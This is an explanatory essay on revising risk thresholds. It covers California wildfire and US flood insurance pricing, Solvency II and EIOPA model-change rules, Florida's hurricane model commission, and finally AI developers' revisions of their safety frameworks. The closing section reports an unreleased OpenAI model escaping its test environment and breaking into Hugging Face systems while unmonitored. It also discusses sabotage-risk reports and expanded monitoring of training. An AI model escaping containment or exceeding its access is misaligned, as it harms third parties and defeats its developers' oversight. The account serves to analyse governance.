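Consumer Watchdog's main objection is that the new estimates are harder to check. Its actuary, Ben Armstrong, said in E&E News' *As insurers leave California, one vows to cover additional risky homes* (2025) that the public used to be able to see each insurer's past losses and follow the calculation. The old average was often wrong, but anyone could find out why. The new rules make the required information public once an insurer files for a rate change, but outsiders still can't rerun a vendor's private model.

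### The first filings and the position in late 2026

Premiums under the new rules first took effect in March 2026, more than eight years after the fires of 2017. By May the state had approved average increases of 6.9% for CSAA, USAA and Mercury, 6.8% for Pacific Specialty and 1.5% for Farmers, according to the California Department of Insurance (2026). The department presented the small increases as a sign that the reforms were working. However, Proposition 103 lets opponents demand a public hearing on any increase above 7%, and four of the five increases were just below that line, so their size is weak evidence of how much the models had changed insurers' estimates of wildfire risk.

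The number of new policies is also in dispute. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, reports Consumer Watchdog's count of 12,189 promised policies, alongside $571 million in rate increases that insurers had requested or won. Only five of the ten companies had promised to sell more, and some of the others said they already met the 85% standard. The department called the count "incomplete and premature" but had not released its own. Balber (2026), in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*, divides the increases by the promised policies to get $47,000 per new policy. That overstates the cost of adding each policy, since existing customers pay the increases for their own cover and insurers would probably have sought some of the increases anyway.

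In October 2026 the FAIR Plan lost 4,951 residential policies, its first monthly decline on record, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). The state partly credited its reforms. But the FAIR Plan's rates also rose by an average of 29% in the middle of that month, which gave customers another reason to seek other coverage. One month of data is too little to separate the two causes.

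The rules may soon change again. Californians elected Jane Kim as insurance commissioner in November. She wants a mandatory public programme for wildfire cover, with premiums that partly reflect each home's risk, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026). The legislature and the governor would have to agree. A public programme would stop insurers from withdrawing wildfire cover, but it would still need a hazard estimate and a rule for updating it.

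### Flood insurance: the 2012 reform and its reversal

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 because private companies sold little flood insurance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. Owners of buildings older than their area's first flood map paid reduced premiums, which FEMA estimated at 40% to 45% of the full-risk price on average. By 2013, after Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, the programme owed the US Treasury about $24 billion.

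The Biggert-Waters Act of July 2012 was meant to end the discounts. Premiums for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded properties would rise by 25% a year until they reached the full-risk price. Owners of other older homes could keep the discount, but a buyer would pay the full price at once. If a new flood map put a home in a more dangerous zone, its premium would rise to the new level over five years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2013 that about 438,000 policies would lose their discounts and 715,000 would keep them until a sale or a lapse in cover.

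For some buyers the change was very large. In FEMA's illustrations, a house with its lowest floor at the height of a 1-in-100 flood cost $1,410 a year to insure, but one four feet lower cost $9,500. Buyers who expect such bills offer less for a house. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent extra cost of $5,000 a year reduces what a buyer should be willing to pay by $100,000. Owners who had kept their discounted premiums could therefore lose much of their savings because of a rule that applied only to the next owner.

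Congress reversed much of the law in March 2014, less than six months after the main increases began, by votes of 306 to 91 in the House and 72 to 22 in the Senate. Representative Maxine Waters, after whom the 2012 act was partly named, helped lead the effort. The Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act restored the discounts for buyers, ordered refunds and cancelled the planned increases for remapped homes. It capped annual increases at 18% for most individual policies but kept the 25% increases for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded properties.

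The episode is better evidence against sudden, unexplained premium increases for people who can't avoid them than against fast adjustment in general. The surviving parts of the law were gradual, which fits the explanation that Congress had moved too fast, but they also fell mainly on businesses and owners of second homes, who attracted less sympathy. Preparation was also poor, since the increases began before FEMA had completed a study, ordered by Congress, of whether people could afford them.

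Although the reform failed, FEMA could still raise premiums faster than before. Until 2012, it could raise average premiums for a class of property by at most 10% a year. Supporters of faster change lost the immediate increases, but the 2014 law raised the annual limit to 15%.

### Risk Rating 2.0 and the 18% cap

FEMA replaced its method of estimating flood risk in October 2021. The old method relied mainly on a property's flood zone and elevation. The new one, called Risk Rating 2.0, is based on catastrophe models and each building's distance from water, the kinds of flood that could reach it and its rebuilding cost. New customers pay the full-risk premium immediately, while existing customers move towards it gradually because the law caps annual increases. FEMA expected 23% of existing policyholders to pay less in the first year, 66% to pay up to $10 a month more and 4% to pay over $20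 a month more.

Suppose a customer pays $1,000 and the full-risk premium is $3,000. The number of renewals needed to reach it is:

n = ln(3) / ln(1.18) ≈ 6.6

The customer therefore reaches the full premium at the seventh renewal. Over the six years before that, the capped premiums total about $6,900 less than the full premiums would have, a gap of more than two years' full premiums. If the full premium rises by 5% a year, catching up takes ten renewals. If it stays at $3,000 and the 25% cap for second homes applies, catching up takes five.

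GAO reported in 2023 that the median premium was $689 and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. About a third of policyholders already paid the full-risk price, but 9% needed increases of more than 300%, which would take at least nine renewals. GAO did not expect 95% of policies to reach that price until 2037 and estimated the total shortfall at $27 billion.

FEMA's adjustment is slow, but it has an advantage over California's old rule. FEMA adopted the new estimate immediately and delayed only the price change, so GAO could calculate what the delay would cost and when it would end. Because California delayed the estimate itself, its premiums could be far below expected losses without any official figure for the gap.

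### Whether slow adjustment is worth its cost

Raising premiums slowly gives people time to save, strengthen their homes or move. Someone who bought a house relying on a published premium has a reasonable complaint if the government triples it a year later. If large increases make homeowners drop their insurance, the programme loses their premiums, and they may need disaster aid after the next flood.

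A cap also limits the damage from a wrong model. Suppose FEMA estimates that a $1,000 premium should be $3,000, but the correct figure is $2,000. If the premium rises by 18% a year, the customer starts to overpay only at the fifth renewal. FEMA has until then to find the mistake. RMS found mistakes in parts of its 2011 hurricane model after two years. FEMA would have to look for errors actively, because a few years of floods provide little evidence about rare losses.

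If the new estimate is right, however, the cap keeps premiums too low for years and somebody else pays the difference, which in flood insurance is mostly the taxpayer. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the flood programme's debt in 2017. GAO also criticised the cap as a way of helping people afford insurance, because it lowers premiums for rich and poor owners alike. A grant based on income could help those who need it while still showing everyone the real price.

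Low premiums also hide danger from people deciding where to live. GAO told Congress in 2010 that repeatedly flooded properties made up about 1% of policies but 25% to 30% of claims. Because the old discounts went mainly to existing buildings, they probably encouraged rebuilding in dangerous places more than they encouraged new construction there. Under Risk Rating 2.0, the owner of a newly built house pays the full premium from the start.

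Private insurers won't absorb such a shortfall indefinitely. When California held premiums below what insurers thought the risk required, they stopped selling policies, and homeowners faced a sudden loss of cover instead of a gradual price increase. A cap on increases is therefore safer where a public programme has to keep selling and has money to cover the gap. Where insurers can leave, the regulator needs to let prices rise faster or find another way to fund the shortfall.

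### Signs that a threshold has gone stale

An old limit can still be right, so its age alone is not enough reason to change it. Several patterns in the two cases would justify a review:

- Insurers leave the places where models show the highest risk but stay elsewhere. In California, the growth of the FAIR Plan made this visible every quarter. A general shortage of capital would make them cut back more widely.
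- The limit changes only after disasters. In Watkins and Lee's simulation, the historical method called for lower wildfire rates in six of the seven years from 2010 to 2016, then for an 83% increase over the next two.
- Known changes in risk have no effect on the limit. Under California's old rule, an insurer could move into more dangerous areas, or a town could clear the brush around it, without changing the permitted rate for years.
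- Companies free to set their own prices, such as reinsurers, charge far more for the same risk than the regulated premium allows. Part of the difference may be profit, so the regulator should compare changes over time as well as levels.
- Requests gather just below a procedural line. When most insurers ask for 6.9%, the regulator is learning about the 7% hearing rule and needs to ask separately what each insurer thinks the risk is.
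- Premiums rise every year, but the share of customers paying the full-risk price does not. The target is then moving about as fast as the cap allows, and the planned date for closing the gap is no longer realistic.

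## Who approves a model change in insurance

When an insurer or regulator finds that a limit is out of date, someone needs the authority to change it. The people who know a hazard model best often gain from a particular answer, since insurers need less capital when an estimate falls and reinsurers can charge more when it rises. Four tests help compare how regulators have handled this conflict of interest. Those who approve a revision should not profit from the result, and they should decide before the new estimate is out of date. Outsiders should be able to see what changed and by how much. The process should also stop a company from trying several models and keeping the one whose result suits it best.

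### Internal models under Solvency II

Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' capital, sets the tolerance for every insurer. Each must hold enough capital to cover its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5%, or enough to survive a 1-in-200 year. This is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). An insurer can calculate it with a standard formula or with its own internal model, which often includes a vendor's catastrophe model.

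An insurer that applies to use an internal model must also submit a policy stating which later changes will count as major and which as minor, and the national supervisor approves both together. Under Article 115 of the directive, quoted in EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, every major change needs the supervisor's approval in advance. The insurer can make minor changes without approval if it follows the policy. Changes to the policy also need approval, since an insurer could otherwise redefine a major change as a minor one and avoid the review.

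The EU rules give no percentage at which a change becomes major. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates the national supervisors, tells insurers in its *Guidelines on the use of internal models* to use several indicators, not only the effect on the solvency capital requirement (SCR). Britain kept much of the regime after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Internal model change policy*, as it stood in December 2024, observed that most firms used a percentage change in the total SCR, but suggested that a fundamental change of method could count as major whatever its effect on that total. Suppose a new version raises flood losses by €50 million and lowers wind losses by the same amount. The total SCR may barely change this year, but it will rise quickly if the insurer then expands in river towns.

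Several minor changes can together count as a major one. Suppose an insurer has a solvency capital requirement of €1,000 million and treats a change of 5% as major. During the year, new storm frequencies add €30 million, corrected building records subtract €25 million and a revised assumption about repair costs adds €10 million. The net change is €15 million, or 1.5%. But the Prudential Regulation Authority recommended adding the sizes of the changes and ignoring their signs, unless the insurer could show why they should offset each other. That gives €65 million, or 6.5%, so the three changes together need approval.

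The British guidance also suggested that insurers could restart the count every year. An insurer making minor changes of 4% a year would then never reach the 5% limit. A badly designed dead band can miss a series of small revisions in the same way. Supervisors have most reason to worry when the changes are repeated reductions. EIOPA's guidelines prevent changes from accumulating unnoticed by comparing each combination of changes with the last model the supervisor approved, unless the supervisor agrees to another reference point. Compared with the last approved model, the insurer's changes would need approval in the second year.

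The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/460* (2015) sets the procedure for a major change. The insurer describes the change and its effect on the results, and shows that the altered model would still meet the legal requirements. The supervisor has 30 days to decide whether the application is complete, and must decide on the change within six months of receiving the complete application. If the supervisor asks for adjustments, the insurer can request a pause while it makes them.

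The full wait can be much longer. According to Life Insurance International, the Prudential Regulation Authority expected most firms to submit no more than one application for model changes a year. If a vendor releases a new hurricane model in February, a month after an insurer submits its yearly application, the insurer would apply the following January and might get a decision in July. By then, one hurricane season would have passed and a second would have begun.

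A delay in approval does less harm when the new risk estimate is higher, because the insurer can hold more capital than the law requires, or cut its exposure, without anyone's permission. But an insurer that would rather do neither has an excuse to wait. EIOPA's guidelines address this by requiring insurers to justify any delay between finding that a model needs changing and changing it.

Supervisors get a good account of what changed. EIOPA's *Changes to the internal model* requires insurers to record the reason for every change and, if the effect is material, to compare results before and after the change at the same valuation date. Using one date separates the effect of the model change from growth in the business. Outsiders could only estimate this split for Cotality's new model version in Texas.

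The public learns much less, because supervisors are not allowed to disclose that an insurer has applied to use an internal model, or that the application was rejected or withdrawn. Confidentiality protects an insurer from rumours that a refusal means it is in trouble, and may make it more willing to discuss weaknesses. However, it also prevents outsiders from checking whether supervisors ever refuse a convenient reduction in the SCR. The supervisor is independent in that it gains nothing from a lower SCR, but policyholders have to trust that its review is sound.

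### EIOPA's catastrophe factors

EU law sets the catastrophe factors for insurers that use the standard formula, so these insurers do not choose a catastrophe model. Each factor covers one combination of country and peril and equals the 1-in-200 loss as a share of total insured value. With a factor of 0.1%, the 1-in-200 loss on €10 billion of insured property is €10 million, before adjustments for the property's location within the country and for how risks offset one another.

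EIOPA's *Opinion on the 2023/2024 (Re)assessment of the Nat Cat Standard Formula* (2025) describes how EIOPA reassesses these factors. At the start of 2023, EIOPA asked national supervisors, insurers' and actuaries' associations and its own network of catastrophe experts which factors looked wrong. Modellers then calculated the 1-in-200 loss for each peril and country under review, mostly using their own databases of insured property. EIOPA sent the anonymised results to the experts, who commented and voted to raise, lower or keep each value. They repeated the process until a single figure remained.

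Hiding vendors' names stops experts from favouring a particular one, but the experts still see the numbers, so someone who wants a low factor can vote for one without knowing whose model produced it. For most of the countries EIOPA was considering for the first time, there was also only one model, so the experts had no second estimate to compare it with.

EIOPA publishes one of its materiality limits as a number. In its previous exercise, in 2018, a peril qualified for the formula if its 1-in-200 loss was more than about a fifteenth of the loss from the region's largest peril. For example, if the largest peril's loss was €1.5 billion, another peril qualified if its loss was above €100 million. For changing a factor already in the formula, EIOPA requires a sufficiently material difference but gives no figure. The 2018 exercise cut Italy's earthquake factor by only 4%, from 0.80% to 0.77%,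 whereas the smallest change in the latest exercise is 17%. Without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether EIOPA has become stricter about small changes or found none worth making.

The latest exercise produced new recommended values for 24 combinations of peril and region. Nine of these had no factor before, while the factor rose for 11 and fell for four. The table gives some of the largest changes.

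| Peril and region | Old factor | New factor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windstorm, Guadeloupe | 2.74% | 6.00% | +119% |
| Windstorm, St Martin | 5.16% | 10.00% | +94% |
| Hail, Luxembourg | 0.03% | 0.10% | +233% |
| Flood, Ireland | none | 0.17% | new |
| Flood, Romania | 0.30% | 0.13% | −57% |
| Earthquake, Romania | 1.70% | 1.00% | −41% |

These changes are recalibrations, because the tolerance is still a 1-in-200-year loss. If the new Guadeloupe figure is right and large losses follow the Pareto tail from the earlier examples, with an exponent of 1.5, the old factor covered only about a 1-in-62-year windstorm loss. Insurers in Romania had been holding capital for earthquake losses well beyond the 1-in-200 level.

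Romania's old earthquake factor dated from 2010. EIOPA now aims to review the factors every three to five years, but the European Commission has to write any change into law. The Commission's draft amendments included new catastrophe parameters, according to Mondaq's *Proposed updates to Solvency II Delegated Regulation published*. The Commission adopted the final regulation in October 2025 and published it in February 2026. In its briefing *Solvency II Delegated Regulation*, the law firm Ashurst expects the regulation to apply from 30 January 2027.

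By then, four years will have passed since EIOPA asked for evidence, about two of them spent on the scientific work and two on the legal process. Evidence that arrived just after the 2023 request might wait three to five years for the next review and another four to take legal effect. That delay is tolerable for earthquakes, whose frequency hardly changes in a decade, but much less so for floods and hail in a warming climate.

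The Commission also adopted the catastrophe factors together with unrelated changes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) says some existing capital rules are too conservative and aims to free insurers' money for investment in the European economy. That aim gives the Commission, which has the final say, a reason to prefer lower requirements. EIOPA's recommendations offer some protection because they list the old and new factors side by side, so anyone can compare them with the law and question any difference.

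The same regulation requires insurers to have procedures against relying too heavily on past data where climate change affects the risk.

### Florida's review commission

In Florida, a public panel called the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology reviews the vendor's model rather than the insurer's use of it. In January 2025 its members included a statistician, a structural engineer, an insurance finance professor, actuaries, the state's emergency management director, the state's insurance consumer advocate and the head of Citizens, the state-run insurer, according to the commission's *Commission Members* (2025). Insurers can use only models the commission has accepted when they apply to change their rates, according to Insurer Brain's reference page *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*.

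The law requires the commission to act independently. The state body that houses it has no authority over its decisions but chooses its chair each year, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Commission Structure* (2025). The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which sells reinsurance to the state's home insurers, pays for the commission's expenses and staff support. Some members represent organisations with a stake in the result. The commission reviewed RMS's version 11 in 2011, and at the end of that year its chair was the chief executive of Citizens, according to the commission's *Report of Activities as of December 31, 2011* (2011).

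The commission's independence comes mainly from its mix of members. A consumer advocate has reason to question an estimate that would raise premiums, while an insurer has reason to question one that would lower them. Vendors have to persuade both, along with academics who can check the engineering and the statistics.

The commission has worked on a two-year cycle since 2009, according to *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* by the law firm Colodny Fass. It first publishes standards and then judges models against them. This timetable suits vendors who release new versions about every two years, but a vendor who finds an important error just after a round ends could face a long wait. Colodny Fass reported that AIR asked for a more flexible process in December 2009.

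Disclosure is the commission's greatest strength. Its standards require vendors to describe what they have changed since the last accepted version and how much each change affects the model's estimate of statewide losses. The commission publishes vendors' submissions and the reports of the professional team that examines them. Outsiders therefore see more than they do under Solvency II, but they still can't rebuild the model because the commission discusses trade secrets in closed meetings.

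The commission held a workshop on short-term hurricane models in January 2009, according to Colodny Fass, but it did not let insurers use the five-year hurricane forecasts in their own rate calculations. It had no such control over reinsurers' prices, so the forecasts still affected what homeowners paid through the cost of reinsurance.

### What boards have to decide

These reviews leave each insurer to decide how much risk to take. If a supervisor approves a model that estimates the 1-in-200 loss at €300 million, the board still has to decide whether to accept a loss of that size. Australia's insurance regulator, APRA, examined how well insurers made this decision after a series of disasters in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 and 2011.

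APRA's *Catastrophe Risk Governance and Management* (2013), a letter to insurers' chairmen and chief executives, asks boards to set an appetite for catastrophe risk. They should not simply adopt the return period in APRA's minimum standard, which doesn't account for an insurer's own circumstances. APRA also expects boards to understand the uncertainty in a model's results and to compare them with other evidence, such as weather records and hypothetical disasters. It considers relying on model results alone "imprudent".

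The review found that some insurers fell far short of this standard. Several had relied on their reinsurance broker to check the model and had not looked for its weaknesses themselves. Others had too little control over which model they used and did not understand the reasons for the choice. A broker can be an excellent modeller, but it also makes money by arranging reinsurance. The insurer's directors cannot judge its advice if they don't know what another model would have shown.

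APRA also found that many insurers allowed for risks missing from the model by planning for a longer return period than the minimum. It preferred that insurers estimate the missing losses where they could and tell the board what they had added. The board can then remove the addition when a new model version includes those losses, so that they aren't counted twice.

The letter has little force if a board ignores it. APRA asked for no formal response, although it said its supervisors would raise the issues in their regular work. A board can act within days of getting a new estimate, much faster than EIOPA or Florida's commission. But its members are also responsible for the company's profits, and their discussions are rarely public. Board approval is a weak check on an estimate that suits the company unless someone outside the business has tested the model first.

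### How prescriptive the rules should be

American bank regulators prescribe very little. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on financial models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

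The guidance relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. Banks should normally test a model before using it. If the need is urgent, they can use it earlier, provided they tell the people who depend on it about its limits and add controls, such as restricting its use. Solvency II has no such exception for a major change to the model that determines an insurer's legally required capital.

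A light rule has advantages. Banks use models for very different purposes, and a test that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Detailed rules also become outdated, as California's wildfire formula did. SR 26-2 avoids that problem, but it offers the least guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it excludes because they are new and changing quickly.

The guidance's weakness is that the reviewer's standing depends on the organisation under review. Under it, a bank should consider conflicts of interest between those who build a model and those who test it, but the bank can adopt a lower estimate without any outsider's agreement. Unlike Solvency II, the guidance does not distinguish major changes from minor ones. Prescriptive rules are most useful for setting who must approve a change and what they must record, because those requirements do not depend on the current science. Rules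 about how to estimate the hazard do, so they need an expiry date or a regular review.

### Choosing a model for its answer

A company can mislead itself with models that are all perfectly respectable. Suppose several vendors each estimate the same probable maximum loss (PML), with independent lognormal errors and a sigma of 0.3, the spread in the earlier example. None of the models is biased towards high or low results. If an insurer always uses the lowest estimate, its typical figure will be:

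true PML × e^(−0.3 × m)

Here m is the average number of standard deviations by which the lowest estimate falls below the centre. It is 0.56 for two models, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four, so the insurer's figure is about 16%, 22% or 27% too low. Checking each model separately would not reveal this bias, because it comes from choosing between them.

When vendors share errors, their estimates are more alike, so an insurer has less to gain by choosing among their models. The four models that the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) ran at the end of November 2025 give an average 1-in-100 loss of $6.22 billion, and the lowest estimate is 13% below that average. Leaving out the highest model cuts the average by 8%, to $5.71 billion.

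Florida's commission judges whether each model is acceptable without requiring it to agree with the others. In 2005, the highest estimate was twice the lowest. When estimates differ that much, an insurer that can choose among accepted models can pick a convenient one. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* reports that the commission rejected a proposal to let each vendor submit more than one model, which could have given insurers more estimates to choose from, but said it would consider the idea again the next year.

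An insurer may want a high loss estimate when it asks a regulator for higher premiums and a low one when it calculates its capital requirement. Solvency II makes it harder to have both, because an insurer that calculates the requirement with an internal model must also use that model to run its business. If the model understates storm losses, the insurer will tend to underprice storm cover.

Applicants must also explain why they prefer any outside model to one of their own, and give the supervisor their SCR under both the internal model and the standard formula, which makes a large reduction easy to see. But the supervisor gets this comparison only from insurers that apply. An insurer that finds its own model would require more capital can stay with the formula without telling the supervisor, unless the supervisor suspects that the formula doesn't fit the insurer's business. The insurers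 that switch will therefore tend to be those whose requirements fall.

Choosing the model, or the weights for a blend, before seeing the results would remove most of the temptation to pick a model for its results. This is difficult when vendors publish industry-wide figures in advance, as RMS did before version 11. A company can still record every model it ran and keep the results of those it rejected. No rule required sponsors of catastrophe bonds to do this when they turned away from RMS in 2011. TWIA publishes the results of all four of its models, so outsiders can calculate the effect of leaving one out.

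## How AI developers have revised their capability thresholds

AI developers write their own capability thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results, whereas an insurer needs a supervisor's approval to make a major change to the model behind its capital requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their frontier safety frameworks several times since 2023, but they seldom say whether a revision reflects new knowledge of the danger, a better way of measuring it or a decision to accept more risk. The reason is often fairly clear from the published texts, but in some important cases it isn't.

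### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, and the ninth version, numbered 3.4, dates from July 2026. In the original, Anthropic committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a capability threshold. That version described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because those levels were for models several generations away.

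Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, with a safety buffer so that the tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. Anthropic set the buffer at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the policy's public log that it had completed its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques.

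The buffer matters much more than the three days, because it made gaps between tests tolerable. An insurer that ignores changes below 10% has to set its working limit lower to compensate. Anthropic had promised that kind of margin without being able to measure it.

Version 2.0 then lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests. This changed an operational threshold but not the stated tolerance. Whether it was an improvement depends on how fast models change. In the formula for weighting noisy readings, the estimate is least accurate just before a new reading. If abilities drift as much in three months as the tests' typical error (s = 1), even perfect tests every six months would leave a larger error at that point than the old tests did. If the drift is slower (s = 0.1), better tests can make up for the longer gap if their typical error falls by about 44%. Anthropic's log gives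 no estimate of the drift or the test error.

The same review found that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Each omission makes a model look less capable than it is, so the errors don't average out, and changing the testing schedule would not fix them. Anthropic thought the omissions were unlikely to have had a large effect, and it began tracking them.

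Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The split made for a better operational threshold, since a model could reach the lower level long before the higher one and need different safeguards at each. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That looks like a new hazard estimate, because it adds a group that might use a model to cause harm.

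In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard so that it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders in general. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so it narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it. The capability threshold did not change, but a model that crossed it could now have less protection against theft by staff. Anthropic's log includes no finding that insiders were less dangerous than it had assumed, and without one, the change amounts to a higher tolerance for the risk of insider theft.

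### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such a case only for models that had crossed the threshold.

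Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy two weeks later. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

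Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with measurement. It said that governments were prioritising competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards the higher levels would need. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the safeguards the company will pursue regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which are not firm commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

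Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced commitments with goals just as the commitments were about to become expensive. The objection is fair for part of the rewrite. Ambiguous tests are a reason to look for better ones, which would improve the operational threshold, whereas cost and competition are reasons to accept more risk. An insurer that raised its limit because reinsurance had become expensive would be changing its risk tolerance. Anthropic did something similar when it stopped promising to meet on its own the standards it still recommends for the industry.

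The best defence of the change is that a commitment protects no one if no developer can keep it. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but that would have raised its risk tolerance without anyone noticing. It rejected that option and explained why before its models reached the higher levels.

Version 3.0 also reworded the AI research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could mean either that overall AI progress would double in speed or that researchers would become twice as productive. Version 3.1, in April, specified the first meaning. The two can differ greatly. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, because it also depends on computing power, then doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace of progress would require four times the productivity.

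Anthropic wrote that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. If its staff had always used the stricter definition, version 3.1 only made the text clearer, but if some had used the other one, it raised the threshold. The public text doesn't show which definition they used, and the log doesn't include an explanation of how the new definition relates to the two levels of 2025. A model could do all of a junior researcher's work without doubling the pace of progress, so the new definition might have raised the threshold just when it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached the old one.

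In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". By that description, the threat model stayed the same and the operational threshold improved. The log doesn't include whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach, so readers have to compare the two versions to find out.

### OpenAI's framework before Astra

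OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, used a scorecard to rate how dangerous a model would be before any safeguards: low, medium, high or critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the top two levels. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

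OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It specifies the amount of harm more precisely than Anthropic does, but doesn't say what likelihood of that harm it would tolerate. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made several kinds of change at once. OpenAI changed the operational threshold by dropping the low and medium levels, which had played no part in its decisions. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because anyone building one needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which is an argument about the hazard itself. OpenAI also said it couldn't fully study the subject without access to classified information, but that is a limit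 on measurement and doesn't show that the hazard is smaller.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to other company policies. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that persuasion by future models might not stay "mundane and reversible". It also criticised the removal of "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers nobody had yet identified. OpenAI would now revise the framework once such a danger became known. That might be soon enough for a hazard that develops slowly, but the revision will start late if a new danger can arrive with the next model.

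Another new clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI has to announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. The reasoning is that OpenAI's model then adds less to a danger that already exists. But if several developers reason this way in turn, their small contributions can add up to a large increase in risk.

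One of the new thresholds could also be met only after the danger had arrived. OpenAI would rate a model Critical for self-improvement if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and kept up that pace for several months. If "several months" means three, about three generations would appear before the condition was met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

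OpenAI promised to halt further development of models at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI research model got out of its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's 2025 framework had already described the danger of a model bypassing the company's controls, so OpenAI had identified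 the threat but misjudged the model's capability.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model that took no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

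Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from graded attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The company estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

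OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends, and OpenAI was also concerned that the benchmark's contents might have leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and discovered two previously unknown flaws during it.

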